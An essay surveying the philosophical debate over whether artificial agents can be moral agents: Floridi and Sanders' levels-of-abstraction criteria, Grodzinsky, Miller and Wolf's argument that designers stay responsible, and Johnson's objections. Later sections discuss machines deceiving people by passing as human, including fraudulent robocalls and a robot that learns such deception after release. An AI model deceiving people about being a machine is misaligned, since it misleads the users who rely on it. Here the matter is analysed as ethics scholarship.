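# Frances Grodzinsky and her co-authors' reply to Floridi and Sanders on artificial moral agency

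## Floridi and Sanders' case that software can be a moral agent

A moral agent, in the usual philosophical sense, is someone who can do right or wrong and be held responsible for it. Adult humans are the standard example. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether an artificial agent (a program, robot or other made system that acts on its surroundings) could also be a moral agent, and about how that would affect the responsibility of the people who build it.

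Luciano Floridi is a philosopher who founded the Digital Ethics Center at Yale University and earlier held a chair at Oxford. J.W. Sanders is a computer scientist who belonged to Oxford's Programming Research Group when he and Floridi were writing on this subject in 2001. Frances Grodzinsky is a computer scientist at Sacred Heart University in Connecticut.

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), Floridi and Sanders argued that a program can be a moral agent without free will, mental states or responsibility, provided one describes it at a suitable level of detail. They called this "mind-less morality". In *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008), Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf used the same method to argue against them that the designer stays responsible. The philosopher Deborah Johnson rejected the idea that computers can be moral agents. Floridi later reworked the 2004 paper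 under his own name in *Artificial agents and their moral nature* (2014), where he tests the theory on cases ranging from a box of beads to a hospital ward.

Philosophers traditionally divide evil into moral evil, which people do, and natural evil, such as earthquakes and famines. Harm done by autonomous programs fits neither category well, so in an earlier paper, *Artificial evil and the foundation of computer ethics*, Floridi and Sanders (2001) proposed a third, artificial evil. They defined an evil action as one that does, or could do, severe and unnecessary damage to the welfare of whatever it affects. Because this definition leaves out the actor's state of mind, it was natural to ask next what sort of thing can act.

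### Levels of abstraction

Their answer depends on a method they took from computer science. An *observable* is a variable with a fixed range of possible values, together with a statement of which feature of the thing being studied it stands for. A *level of abstraction*, or LoA, is a finite, non-empty set of observables. Choosing a level means choosing which features to look at and ignoring the rest.

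Floridi's chapter explains this with an overheard conversation about an object the listener never identifies. It is probably a car, perhaps a motorcycle, conceivably an aeroplane. Anne, a collector who may want to buy it, says that it has an anti-theft device, is kept in a garage and has had only one owner. Ben, who tinkers in his spare time, has noticed that the engine is not the original, the body has been repainted and the leather is very worn. Carole, an economist, talks about fuel consumption, a stable market value and the price of spare parts. Each speaker has a different set of observables, roughly those of an owner, a mechanic and an insurer, and each set yields a different model of the same object, though none of the speakers is wrong.

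If Delia joins in and asks about everything Anne and Ben have mentioned, her level of abstraction includes both of theirs. Floridi calls her level lower, or more concrete, and Anne's higher, or more abstract, because Anne leaves out things Delia asks about.

Floridi denies that anything can count as anything if one picks a convenient level. People can rank levels by how informative or coherent the resulting models are and how well they fit the data, and two analyses at the same level compete directly. Floridi and Sanders (2004) also addressed the charge of relativism in *Levellism and the Method of Abstraction*, a general account of the method that uses agenthood as one of its examples. The reply to that charge shows that some levels are better than others, but it doesn't settle which level is right for deciding who or what is a moral agent, the question behind most of the later dispute.

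### Three criteria for an agent

To find a level of abstraction suited to agency, Floridi starts with a human being, Jan, and disregards almost every detail about Jan. At this very abstract level, Jan is an agent simply because Jan affects the surroundings, and an earthquake is an agent for the same reason. Because this level ignores too much, Floridi adds observables back until earthquakes no longer qualify but people still do.

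He does this in terms of states and transitions. A thing is in some state at each moment, and transition rules govern how it passes from one state to the next. The three criteria that result appear in the abstract of the 2004 paper too, so they belong to both authors:

- *Interactivity*: the thing and its environment can act on each other, as when a program takes input and gives output.
- *Autonomy*: it can change its state without a stimulus from outside.
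- *Adaptability*: its interactions can change the transition rules themselves, so that it seems to learn from experience.

These properties are weaker than their names suggest. Floridi considers a thermostat that changes colour when something in the room changes. To an observer who sees only the colour, the device is autonomous, because it changes with no visible prompting. To an observer who can also see the room, it is interactive and no longer autonomous. Similarly, a rock does not interact with anything in thirty seconds of video, but an observer who could watch it for long enough to see erosion would have to call it interactive.

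### The matchbox machine

The most important example is MENACE, the Matchbox Educable Noughts and Crosses Engine, which the computer scientist Donald Michie described in 1961. It learns to play noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) without electronics. It uses about 300 matchboxes, one for each position that can arise on the machine's turn. Each box contains coloured beads, and each colour stands for a legal move. To make a move, the operator finds the box for the current position and draws a bead at random.

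MENACE learns after each game. If it has lost, the operator goes to every box used in that game and removes the bead for the move it made. After a draw the operator doubles the number of those beads, and after a win quadruples it. Suppose a box holds one bead for each of five free squares, so that each move has a 20% chance. If MENACE plays a corner from that box and wins, four of the eight beads are now corner beads, and the chance of playing that corner next time is 50%. A draw would have made it two out of six, or 33%. A loss would have removed the corner bead from the box. Over enough games the losing moves disappear, and MENACE stops losing.

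Whether this contraption is an agent depends, for Floridi, on what the observer can see.

| What the observer sees | Interactive | Autonomous | Adaptive | Agent? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The board during a single game | yes | yes | no | no |
| The boards and results of a series of games | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| The series, plus the boxes, beads and instructions | yes | yes | no | no |

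An observer of a single game cannot tell that MENACE would play differently next week. Over a series of games, ordinary statistics show that its way of choosing moves is changing, so it qualifies as an agent. Someone who opens the boxes, however, finds that the instructions have stayed the same: draw a bead from the right box, play the move, then adjust the beads. Only the number of beads has changed, and the beads are part of the machine's state. Since its state has changed under a fixed rule, MENACE no longer counts as adaptable or, therefore, as an agent.

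Floridi's text is not quite consistent here. When he defines adaptability, he says it may follow from the other two criteria if a thing stores its transition rules in an internal state that the observer can see. An opened MENACE seems to fit this description, yet he rules it out. One can reconcile the two passages by treating the bead counts as data used by a fixed rule, rather than as rules themselves. But then whether MENACE counts as adaptable depends largely on what the observer decides to call a rule.

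Floridi's reason for preferring the view from outside the boxes is historical. Anyone could read the code of early software, but most users of commercial software cannot see the code. He thinks the appropriate level for such software is one that conceals the code, and at that level a program that learns is an agent. He says the same of an email filter that learns its user's preferences. But this reasoning depends on access to the code, which varies from person to person. The company that sells the filter can read its code even if the customer cannot, and Grodzinsky and her co-authors take up this point.

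### H, W and the patient

Floridi calls an agent a moral agent if and only if it is capable of morally qualifiable action, which is action that can cause moral good or evil. He means the definition to be neutral between people who judge actions by their results and people who judge them by their intentions.

He then applies it to a hospital. An observer watches two agents, H and W, through a security camera. Both take readings of a patient's health, change the room's temperature on their own decision, and revise their procedures based on which treatments worked or failed. If H kills the patient and W cures her, these are plainly moral actions. Each agent responded to the situation, could have acted differently, and was not merely following fixed orders. One is human and the other is artificial, but the observer cannot tell which. Floridi argues that anyone in that position has to count artificial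 agents as moral agents.

Floridi's model for this is Alan Turing's imitation game, which he admires because Turing fixed what the judge could observe before asking whether a machine was intelligent. The hospital case requires an opponent to name the missing observable. It cannot show that nothing is missing, because Floridi chose both what the camera would record and the three criteria. *Levels of abstraction and morality*, a critical study of the theory, describes it as holding that moral agents are systems viewed through a particular level of abstraction. That seems fair, and a critic who thinks the level leaves out what matters will not be persuaded by the fact that H and W are indistinguishable at that level.

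### What the opponent might want to add

Floridi considers four candidates and treats goals most briefly. He replies that one could easily add goal-directed behaviour to the list of observables, and that H and W would both still pass, since many programs display it. He leaves it out because he wants the theory to also cover moral effects that arise from groups and institutions.

A harder objection is that a moral agent must intend what it does and be aware of doing it. Floridi answers that nobody can count on direct access to another's mental states, so an analysis should rest on what its author has declared observable. He adds that a consequentialist, who judges actions by their effects on welfare, could go on treating human beings as moral agents even if they were zombies with no feelings or thoughts. No doubt a consequentialist could, but anyone who thinks the killer's intentions determine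 whether a death is a killing in the moral sense is not a consequentialist. Nor does the difficulty of observing intentions make them irrelevant, since courts face that difficulty every day and still ask about them.

Floridi wants to stay out of the old debate about freedom and determinism. He says artificial agents are free in the sense that they are non-deterministic, and that they meet the usual practical test because they could have acted differently had they chosen differently. This reply depends heavily on the level of abstraction. Floridi points out that a level typically hides the observables that would make a transition deterministic, so a program with no randomness may look free to a user and mechanical to an engineer.

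Floridi concedes far more to the objection from responsibility, the only one he thinks has real strength. He agrees that it would be ridiculous to praise or blame a program. The opponent concludes that calling something a moral agent is meaningless if it cannot be responsible. Floridi calls the assumption behind this a juridical fallacy, because it reduces all moral assessment to who deserves praise or punishment.

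Floridi separates accountability from responsibility. An agent is *accountable* for something morally good or bad if it is the source of it. It is also *responsible*, and so open to praise or blame, only if it had the right intentional states. An agent can therefore be accountable without being responsible. Oedipus, for example, killed his father and married his mother after doing his best to avoid both. Floridi considers him the source of those evils but not responsible for them. A search-and-rescue dog that finds a missing person and saves a life is playing a game, so it isn't responsible either, but Floridi counts it as the source of a good action and therefore as a moral agent. Parents, too, correct small children long before they hold them responsible.

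Oedipus is an adult with a full mental life who lacks responsibility for two acts, so we can learn little from his case about a thing that could never be responsible for any act. The dog is a closer match, but many people would say that it saved a life and still deny that it is a moral agent, and the example gives them no reason to change their minds.

In ordinary English, an accountable person can be asked for an explanation. Floridi uses "accountable" in a sense close to "cause", and he compares re-engineering a harmful program to building higher banks along a river, which punishes nobody. On his theory, the only reason the river is not accountable is that it fails the three criteria for being an agent, so those criteria alone must distinguish a moral agent from a flood.

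### The morality threshold

If blame is out of place, people still need a way to judge an artificial agent good or bad. Floridi and Sanders proposed a threshold. An agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any action violates it. In the 2014 chapter, Floridi expresses this with a function f, which takes the values x(t) of all the observables at the chosen level at time t and returns a single value. People agree beforehand on a tolerance τ, and the agent is good if f(x(t)) ≤ τ at every t.

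For an email filter, f can be the percentage of messages that it sorts wrongly. If the tolerance is 1%, a filter that misfiles 3 of 200 messages (1.5%) fails and counts as morally bad. One that misfiles 2 of 200 is exactly at the limit and passes. In 2001 Floridi and Sanders were stricter and counted a filter as morally bad if it misfiled a single message. Floridi thinks a percentage is more realistic for a filter that keeps learning.

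He does not discuss the period over which to count errors. A filter that gets its first message wrong has an error rate of 100% at that moment. Since the definition applies "at every t", somebody has to set this period as well as the tolerance.

For a hospital thermostat that monitors patients, the function would measure the distance between the patients' actual well-being and the well-being the staff want for them. Floridi also constructs a threshold for MENACE by supposing that a company sells a computer game with MENACE as the opponent. The machine behaves unethically if it is still losing after an agreed number of practice games, because customers would win too easily and the product might fail. He admits that this example is somewhat contrived. It also shows that the formula alone determines little, since it works equally well for a patient's health and for a dull game. The moral content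 comes from the tolerance, which Floridi says human beings set by ethical judgement. For human agents, he expects thresholds to be only partly quantifiable and mostly a matter of consensus.

### What becomes of the makers

Floridi accepts the traditional view that programmers should be held accountable when software does harm as often perfectly appropriate, but he denies that one can always find a person to hold accountable. Teams write software, and managers' decisions may matter as much as the programmers'. Requirements documents, ready-made components of uncertain origin, and years of maintenance by people who never met the original programmers also shape the code. Programs interact in ways that nobody foresaw, some adapt, and others generate some of the code. In such cases, he would rather name the artificial agent as the source of the evil than insist on finding a human culprit. On this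 view, HAL, the computer that kills astronauts in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, is accountable though not responsible, if it meets the criteria for an agent.

In practice, people can monitor and modify a faulty agent, move it to a disconnected part of the network, or delete it without a backup. Floridi notes that antivirus programs already offer much the same options of repair, quarantine and deletion. He also reviews the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, the computing profession's main society. He finds that its sixteen rules for ethical conduct all make sense as requirements on a program, except perhaps the duty to improve public understanding.

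Floridi does not mean to excuse creators. He says that the concept of responsibility is not redundant and that we need to understand better how it applies to the makers of new agents and environments. He describes their duty as stewardship of what they create. But he gives the idea only a few lines and does not say what a steward owes when a program harms someone. His list of obstacles is also weaker than it looks, because it shows only that responsibility for software is often spread over many people and hard to trace, not that nobody has it.

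### Agency without intelligence

The University of Hertfordshire counts 716 citations of Floridi and Sanders' 2004 paper in the Scopus database. Researchers still use the paper's three criteria to define the AI agents of the 2020s, sometimes with changes. *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) points out that the criteria omit goals, although people typically design artificial systems to meet specific objectives, and combines them with a rival account that includes goal-directed behaviour. In medicine, *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (2026) discusses the criteria alongside newer proposals that treat agency as a matter of degree.

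Floridi now applies the idea to AI as a whole. In *AI as Agency Without Intelligence* (2023) he turned to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. He thinks the popular comparison with parrots is only partly right, because the models recombine what they have learned into new text. He considers them important because engineers have separated the ability to act successfully from the need to understand anything. Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*, which opens an online discussion of his book on the ethics of AI, reports his view that "artificial agency" would be more accurate than "artificial intelligence". In a reply in the same discussion, he cites his 2004 paper with Sanders for the idea of AI as a new form of agency. He has also written a chapter under that title for *Contemporary Debates in the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), edited by Nyholm, Kasirzadeh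 and Zerilli. According to *A Criminology of Machines* (2025), he distinguishes this agency from biological purposefulness, mechanical determinism and human intentionality.

In 2004 Floridi and Sanders presented it as an advantage of their approach that it avoided the question of whether artificial agents have minds. Floridi now goes further and says they do not. *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, Moritz College of Law's announcement of a lecture of his, describes AI systems as acting effectively and solving problems "without any understanding, intention, or genuine reasoning". The 2004 argument does not depend on this description, since a program that did understand what it was doing would meet the three criteria just as well.

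## Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf's case that the designer stays responsible

Floridi gave the makers of artificial agents a duty of stewardship but said little about what it involves. Grodzinsky and two other computer scientists, Keith Miller and Marty Wolf, took this up from the programmer's point of view. In *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, they asked whether an agent that changes its own programming could become so autonomous that its original designer is no longer responsible for what it does, and concluded that it could not. They credited Floridi and Sanders with defining autonomy, accountability and responsibility, but thought the two had not looked deeply into questions like this one, which designers need answered.

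Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf accepted the idea of an artificial agent. In *Developing Artificial Agents Worthy of Trust* (2011), they repeated their 2008 definition, which amounts to Floridi and Sanders' three criteria in slightly different words. They disagreed with Floridi and Sanders about whether such an agent is a *moral* agent and who is responsible for what it does.

### Two views and three tables

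The argument uses two levels of abstraction. LoA1, the user view, contains what a user can observe of the system. LoA2, the designer view, contains what the designer can observe and is the more concrete of the two. Gordana Dodig-Crnkovic, in a chapter of Demir (2012), *Luciano Floridi’s Philosophy of Technology*, quotes the three authors on their interest in levels that are "more concrete (i.e., where implementation details are visible)".

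The label LoA2 can mislead anyone who reads the two papers together. Floridi and Sanders, according to *Levels of abstraction and morality*, use it for the level at which systems count as moral agents, while Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf use it for a level at which some of the same systems are not moral agents.

The designer can see the table that controls the agent, but the user usually cannot. In computing, such a table typically pairs each situation with what the program should do in it. Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf distinguish unmodifiable, modifiable and fully modifiable tables. In their 2011 paper, they describe adaptation as ranging from a change in the value of one variable to code that rewrites itself, and one can read the difference between a modifiable and a fully modifiable table as a difference along that range.

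An email filter can serve as an illustration, though it is not the authors' own. Suppose the designer starts with three rows:

1. If a sender has three or more complaints, put the message in the junk folder.
2. Otherwise, put it in the inbox.
3. When the user marks a message as junk, add one complaint to the sender's count.

| Table | Rows | What the filter can rewrite |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unmodifiable | 1 to 3 | Nothing; the complaint counts change, but the rows do not |
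| Modifiable | 1 to 3, plus row 4: if the user rescues more than a tenth of the month's junked messages, raise the limit in row 1 by one | The limit in row 1 |
| Fully modifiable | 1 to 4, plus row 5: try out new rows and keep those that leave the user with the fewest corrections | Every row, including rows 4 and 5 |

With the unmodifiable table, a user who marks three newsletters from a shop as junk finds the fourth in the junk folder. To the user, the filter has learned something, but the designer sees the same three rows as before and a count that has gone from zero to three. With the modifiable table, a user who rescues 30 of 200 junked messages (15%) causes the filter to raise its limit from three complaints to four, which changes one row in a way the designer provided for. With the fully modifiable table, the filter might after a year be junking everything that strangers send after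 midnight, under a row that nobody wrote. It might also have replaced its test for which rows to keep.

Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf write *learning\** and *intentionality\** for the machine counterparts of human learning and human intentionality (roughly, the mind's capacity to be about something or to aim at something). The star lets them discuss these capacities in a program while leaving open how closely they resemble ours. In the illustration, a filter that rewrites its rows after corrections would be a candidate for learning\*, and one that chose its rows to reach a goal would be a candidate for intentionality\*.

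### The agent with a fixed table

Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf make two counter-claims against Floridi and Sanders. One concerns an agent with an unmodifiable table, and it goes as follows:

1. A user may be unable to tell an artificial agent from a human one.
2. The designer can see the agent's table, and can see that it never changes.
3. This distinguishes the artificial agent from a human agent.
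4. The artificial agent is therefore not a moral agent, and the designer bears full responsibility for its behaviour.

The argument contributes an observable. Floridi's opponents have to say what the security camera missed in his hospital case, and they can now answer that it missed whether the thing on the ward runs on a table that never changes. Since the designer can check this, Floridi cannot object that his critics rely on hidden mental states.

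Floridi and Sanders had already allowed for most of this argument. A filter with an unmodifiable table is like MENACE, which no longer counts as an agent once someone opens the boxes. Both sides can agree that the filter looks adaptable to its user but not to its designer. They disagree about whose description should determine its moral standing, and the fact that the designer sees more does not resolve that disagreement.

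The move from step 3 to step 4 also needs a premise, because many differences between machines and people have no moral importance. Perhaps the premise is that a moral agent must be able to revise the rules it acts on. That is plausible, but Floridi and Sanders also hold it, as their adaptability criterion, so their critics can't use it against them. If the premise is instead that a moral agent's rules must not come entirely from someone else, the disagreement is real, because it concerns where the table came from rather than how the agent behaves.

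*Artificial moral agents are infeasible with foreseeable technologies*, which is presented as confirming the 2008 paper's claims, develops a criterion of this kind. Its first example is a mousetrap, which follows a rule (monitor the pressure on the trigger, and spring if it exceeds a threshold). People supplied that rule, so the people who designed, built and set the trap hold all the responsibility for it. For more complicated systems, one asks who or what supplied the rules, then who or what supplied that supplier's rules, and so on. If every such chain ends after a finite number of steps with human beings outside the system, the system is not a moral agent and those human beings are responsible for it.

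The criterion does not apply to an adult in her right mind because Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf count her as one of the people who supply her own rules. They propose this without deriving it from anything. Someone who traced her rules to her parents and teachers would get a different result. Still, a criterion based on origin gives a reason why the difference between the machine and the person should matter morally, which the fixed table alone cannot do.

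A fixed table is also a weak basis for a moral verdict. In the illustration, the modifiable filter rewrites the limit in row 1. The designer could instead write "if a sender has reached the current limit" in that row and keep the limit in a separate settings file. The filter would then treat every message exactly as before, but its table would never change. It would be odd if this change moved the filter from one moral category to another. The same doubt arose over whether MENACE's beads are rules or data, and taking the designer's point of view does not remove it.

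If the machine bears none of the responsibility, human beings bear all of it, but the designer may not bear it in "full". Whoever set the mousetrap shares the blame. A hospital that installed the email filter on its emergency inbox, against the maker's instructions, would bear considerable responsibility even though the maker had fixed every row of the table. The claim is easier to defend if it means only that no responsibility passes to the machine, and leaves the division among people to a separate argument.

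### The agent that rewrites its own table

Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf's other counter-claim is that the designer retains strong moral responsibility even in the case most favourable to Floridi and Sanders. In that case, the agent has a fully modifiable table, is capable of learning\* and intentionality\*, and meets all the conditions Floridi and Sanders set for moral agency.

This claim is more cautious than the one they make about fixed tables. It doesn't depend on denying that the machine is a moral agent, and they now call the designer's responsibility "strong" rather than "full", which leaves room for someone or something else to share it.

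Floridi seems able to accept the claim that the designer stays responsible. He calls the machine accountable but not responsible, which does not release the designer, and his remarks on stewardship suggest that he would not want it to. If Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf are disagreeing with him, their most likely target is his willingness to end an investigation at the machine when the human contribution is hard to trace. They would continue it to the people who made the agent, however thoroughly the agent has since rewritten itself. The two sides differ here much more about what to do after something has gone wrong than about what the machine is.

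Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf would have more to argue about if intentionality\* turned out to be real intentionality. By Floridi's own test, the machine could then be responsible as well as accountable, which would raise the question of whether its responsibility reduced the designer's. It need not, because blame is not a fixed quantity. Two people who plan a burglary together are not each half as guilty as a lone burglar. Dodig-Crnkovic, in Demir's volume, thinks the 2008 conclusion should surprise nobody. She argues that people have free will and still share responsibility within the social and technical systems they belong to, and that a machine with some equivalent of free will would be no more autonomous than they are.

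The comparison with people also creates a difficulty, because parents are responsible for much of what a small child does but very little of what that child does as an adult. If a machine came to resemble an adult, someone would have to explain why its designer's responsibility doesn't fade as a parent's does. A designer has more control than any parent, since the designer chooses the starting table, including the rows that govern how it may change. Whether that control is enough to justify the difference depends on how much the starting table still affects what the machine does after years of rewriting.

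One way out is to say that no such machine exists. *Artificial moral agents are infeasible with foreseeable technologies* examines self-modifying code, machine learning, evolutionary computing and several other techniques, and finds that in each case the program alters its behaviour, sometimes drastically, but the part that does the altering stays as a human programmer wrote it. In the email illustration, the filter could not reach row 5. The paper treats neural nets, which are among the keywords of *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, slightly differently. The states of some units might come to define the rules that others use, so that the network as a whole supplied its own rules, but if human beings determine those states by training the network, they still supply the rules.

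On this account, the systems that people usually describe as rewriting themselves have modifiable tables but not fully modifiable ones, so their makers remain responsible. The paper's survey covers the technology of 2015 and can go out of date. More importantly, it doesn't help with the case that Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf posed. If a system did rewrite the part that rewrites it, the chain of suppliers would loop and never reach a human outside it. The criterion would then no longer rule out moral agency, and the paper's procedure for assigning responsibility, which applies only to systems the criterion has ruled out, would not identify the designer or anyone else as responsible. The paper therefore confirms the claim about fixed tables much better than the claim about fully modifiable ones.

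### Responsibility for letting the agent loose

The 2011 paper on trust gives a better reason for holding the designer responsible in the hard case. Grodzinsky and colleagues point out that the makers of an unmodifiable agent can set its parameters and test them. Once an agent can modify itself in response to circumstances nobody foresaw, testing becomes impractical, and probably impossible in any reasonable time, unless the designer has shielded some safeguards from later changes. Even those safeguards may be vulnerable. Grodzinsky and colleagues therefore want artificial agents to be "boringly predictable", with effective safeguards that severely limit self-modification after release, and they suggest that it may be wiser to avoid self-modifying agents altogether.

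Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf add that seemingly autonomous behaviour may hide the role of the developers who launched the agent but does not absolve them. On this view, designers are responsible because they controlled the decision to release a program whose later behaviour could not be tested. The designer of an email filter may never have written the row that junks midnight email, but did build a filter able to write such a row and put it on other people's computers. One can judge that choice without predicting the row.

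It also makes sense of Demir's summary of the 2008 paper, that designers' ethical responsibilities significantly *increase* with artificial agents because the relationship between the user view and the designer view becomes more intricate. This is easy to accept if "responsibilities" means duties, since someone releasing an agent that can rewrite itself should test, restrict and warn more than someone releasing a calculator. It does not follow that the designer deserves more blame whenever the agent does harm, because a designer who met all these duties might deserve rather little. "Strong moral responsibility" could mean a heavy duty or heavy blame, and the decision to release the agent supports the first reading more firmly.

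### Machines that pass for human

Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky later applied the contrast between what users and makers can see to a narrower problem. In *Behind the Mask: Machine Morality* (2012), they asked whether it is evil, in Floridi's sense of damaging the world of information, for a machine to pass as a human being. The relevant observable is the machine's "non-humanness", which the developer can always observe but a user may not be able to.

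Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf count six possible actors: the developer, the robot, the user, the developer with the robot, the user with the robot, and all three together. "Developer" can mean a single programmer, a team or a whole corporation, which partly answers Floridi's complaint that one can rarely attribute software to an individual. They then ask who acts and who is affected, for pairs of these parties and for the rest of society.

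When Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf treat the developer as the actor, the robot is "the means by which the developer acts upon the user", so its conduct embodies the developer's moral action. When they treat the robot itself as the actor, they follow Floridi and give it accountability without responsibility. They evidently saw no conflict between that division and their own view of developers, which is further evidence that the 2008 claim about self-rewriting agents is compatible with his theory.

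Whether the masquerade is wrong depends on how people use it. A robot that plays Abraham Lincoln in a museum is harmless, but one that poses as a bank customer to rob the bank is not. In these examples, Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf judge the act of deploying the robot rather than the act of building it. They also worry about milder cases, since a person who mistakes a robot for a human reasons from a false assumption. In a fire, for example, someone might save a well-liked robot while people die. Users get used to machines and stop noticing reminders, so a developer who aims for a convincing human likeness has to find a way to keep reminding them that they are dealing with a machine.

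Their discussion of fraudulent automated phone calls limits the earlier claims of full responsibility. They place the moral responsibility on the human who chose to deploy the robot for that purpose, even though that person may have had no part in designing it. They also mention a machine that *learns* to pass as human after its release, and say that this raises important further questions. This is the same problem as in 2008, that an agent can do things its designer did not put into it, but their analysis of the six actors does not address it.

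In *Developing Automated Deceptions and the Impact on Trust*, Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2015) asked what deception is, when a developer may build it into a product, and whether people are right to trust a machine because its technology enchants them. They also examined the developer's role and responsibility where people and artificial agents have to trust each other. Sharkey and Sharkey (2021), writing about deception in social robots, report that, by the 2015 paper's definition, a machine deceives another agent if that agent, because of how the machine acts, takes it for a person or a different living creature, or treats it as one. They add that the paper focuses mainly on developers' intentional and successful attempts to deceive.

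This focus places the intention in a person, as Floridi's theory also requires before anyone can be blamed. Responsibility is easy to assign when developers design a chatbot to sound like a human clerk. A program that learned to do this by itself could still mislead people, but no developer would have intended the deception, so the developer could be blamed at most for carelessness.

Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf remained sceptical that the machine itself has any moral standing as an agent. In 2011 they used levels of abstraction as Floridi and Sanders had, but expressly declined to concede that an artificial agent is a moral agent. Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017), in *This “Ethical Trap” is for Roboticists, Not Robots*, looked at the publicity for an experiment in which a simulated robot tried to keep simulated humans from falling into a hole, and concluded that it was misleading to suggest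 that the robot was making ethical decisions. In their view, a decision is ethical only if it is part of a process by which the agent develops ethical expertise. An agent with an unmodifiable table could hardly meet that condition, but they did not show that one with a fully modifiable table never could.

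## Deborah Johnson and others on whether computers can be moral agents

Two years before Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf's reply, Deborah Johnson, then at the University of Virginia, argued in *Computer systems* (2006) that no computer could be a moral agent. She complained that the debate forced people to say either that computers are moral agents or that morality has nothing to do with them. She defended a position in between, that computers are "moral entities" but not, on their own, moral agents.

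### Five conditions for an action

Johnson starts from the philosophy of action, which separates what an agent does from what merely happens. Anyone can explain a sneeze by its causes. To explain why someone fired a gun, one can also give reasons, by citing what the person believed, wanted and intended. From an account she had worked out with the philosopher Thomas Powers, Johnson takes five conditions that behaviour must meet to count as an action and so be open to moral judgement:

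1. The agent has an internal state made up of beliefs, desires and other mental states, one of which is an "intending to act".
2. There is an outward, bodily event: the agent does something.
3. The internal state causes that event and directs it rationally at some state of the world.
4. The event has an outward effect.
5. The effect falls on a *patient*, meaning someone or something that the agent can harm or help.

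Johnson thinks computers meet the last four without much difficulty. A computer's internal states cause it to change the pixels on a screen, make sounds and alter other machines. These effects can reach a patient, as when a signal switches off a life-support machine. A computer's internal states are just as physical as its outward behaviour, but so are a human being's brain states, and Johnson doesn't count this against the computer.

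Johnson's case against computers rests on the first condition, especially the intending to act. She imagines two men, John and Jack, with identical beliefs and desires. Both believe that a woman called Mary is about to do something reprehensible, want to stop her, and see a gun within reach. John picks it up and shoots, but Jack does not. For Johnson, the difference is that John freely formed an intending to act. She admits that this freedom is somewhat mysterious, but holds that morality makes no sense without it. In her view, computers have no mental states, and even if their states could count as mental, computers would still lack intendings that arise from freedom.

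A defender of computers can reply that some programs, such as neural networks, are non-deterministic too, much as Floridi says of artificial agents. Johnson answers that these programs are not free in the way humans are. She then retreats to the weaker claim that we can't know whether their non-determinism is like ours in the respect that matters morally. This is easier to believe, but it doesn't support her conclusion that computers can *never* be moral agents, because it leaves open the possibility that a computer's freedom resembles ours.

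Johnson's example of John and Jack does not close this gap. A determinist would say that if the two men behaved differently, they must have differed in some other way, perhaps in how strongly they wanted to stop Mary, and that Johnson has stipulated that they did not. The example clarifies her view of freedom but gives those who reject it no reason to accept it.

### The designer, the artifact and the user

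Johnson argues that computers have *intentionality*, which here means that they are directed at things in the world, although they have no intendings. This positive claim is the stronger half of her paper and needs no theory of free will. The designer of a search engine builds it to turn a certain kind of input into a certain kind of output, without specifying every output in advance. The engine then stays ready to behave that way until a user types something. A stick also responds in a regular way when someone swings it at a rock, but nobody designed the stick. Johnson therefore treats computers as part of morality and leaves natural objects out.

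According to Johnson, whatever a computer does involves the intentionality of its designer, its user and the system itself. She calls this a triad and thinks that moral evaluation should cover all three.

Her simplest example is a landmine. Soldiers bury it during a battle, and many years later a child steps on it and dies. Johnson thinks it would be a mistake to call the mine autonomous or to class it with natural hazards, even though it went off without human help and had to go off once the child's weight was on it. Neither the designer nor the soldiers meant to kill this child, but their intentions explain why the mine was in the field and why it exploded under pressure.

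She then considers a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers and plants a worm in each one it finds. The program reports back to the person who launched it and learns from its attempts which technique works best on each kind of machine, so that eventually neither its designer nor its user knows precisely how it works. Johnson denies that the learning changes anything, because the program learns as its designer programmed it to. She argues that if the designer and user do not know exactly what it will do, they are taking a risk and should be careful about what they release.

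This seems inconsistent with her summary of the standard account, according to which people are not responsible for consequences they could not foresee. The designer of the worm program could not foresee every technique it would use. The two statements are consistent if the designer is responsible for running a foreseeable risk rather than for each unforeseen result, which is close to the best argument Grodzinsky and her colleagues have for holding designers responsible. The example is also an easy one, because the designer and the user both set out to break into other people's computers. A hospital program that learned to do something harmful would be a harder test. Johnson also does not say how to divide the blame. Even if designer, artifact and user "acted as one", a court would still have to decide whether the designer or the user should pay.

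### Whether to call a computer an agent

Johnson also thinks it is dangerous to call a computer an independent moral agent, because doing so disconnects its behaviour from the people who created and deployed it. People may then suppose that technology develops by its own logic, and stop trying to influence its direction.

Johnson and Miller (2008) made this objection to Floridi and Sanders in *Un-making artificial moral agents*. Keith Miller also replied to Floridi and Sanders in a paper with Grodzinsky and Wolf. The two papers appeared in volume 10 of *Ethics and Information Technology*, on pages 115 to 121 and 123 to 133.

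Luthra (2018) sets out Johnson and Miller's argument in *How do we Develop Ethically Aware AI?*, a master's thesis at the University of Amsterdam. Johnson and Miller think it misleading to ask whether artificial agents can be moral agents, and would rather ask how people should think of computer systems that behave independently. Their tradition treats technology as partly a social construction. On this view, a new technology has "interpretive flexibility", meaning that its makers, buyers and other interested groups have not yet agreed what it is or what it is for.

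Luthra illustrates the idea with the electronic synthesizer. In the 1960s Bob Moog and Don Buchla independently built instruments from similar technology. Moog's had a keyboard, while Buchla, who did not want to be limited to the twelve-note scale, used touch-sensitive pads. Moog's version won, partly because of what consumers wanted. Johnson and Miller think the meaning of "artificial agent" is still open, as the synthesizer's design once was. They recommend avoiding both that term and "artificial moral agent", to keep technology tethered to human beings.

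Luthra replies that studying machines as if they were moral agents does not require denying human responsibility, and may even help people see how much of it a complex technology requires. Miller's paper with Grodzinsky and Wolf supports this view, since the three use "artificial agents" in the title and still insist on the designer's responsibility.

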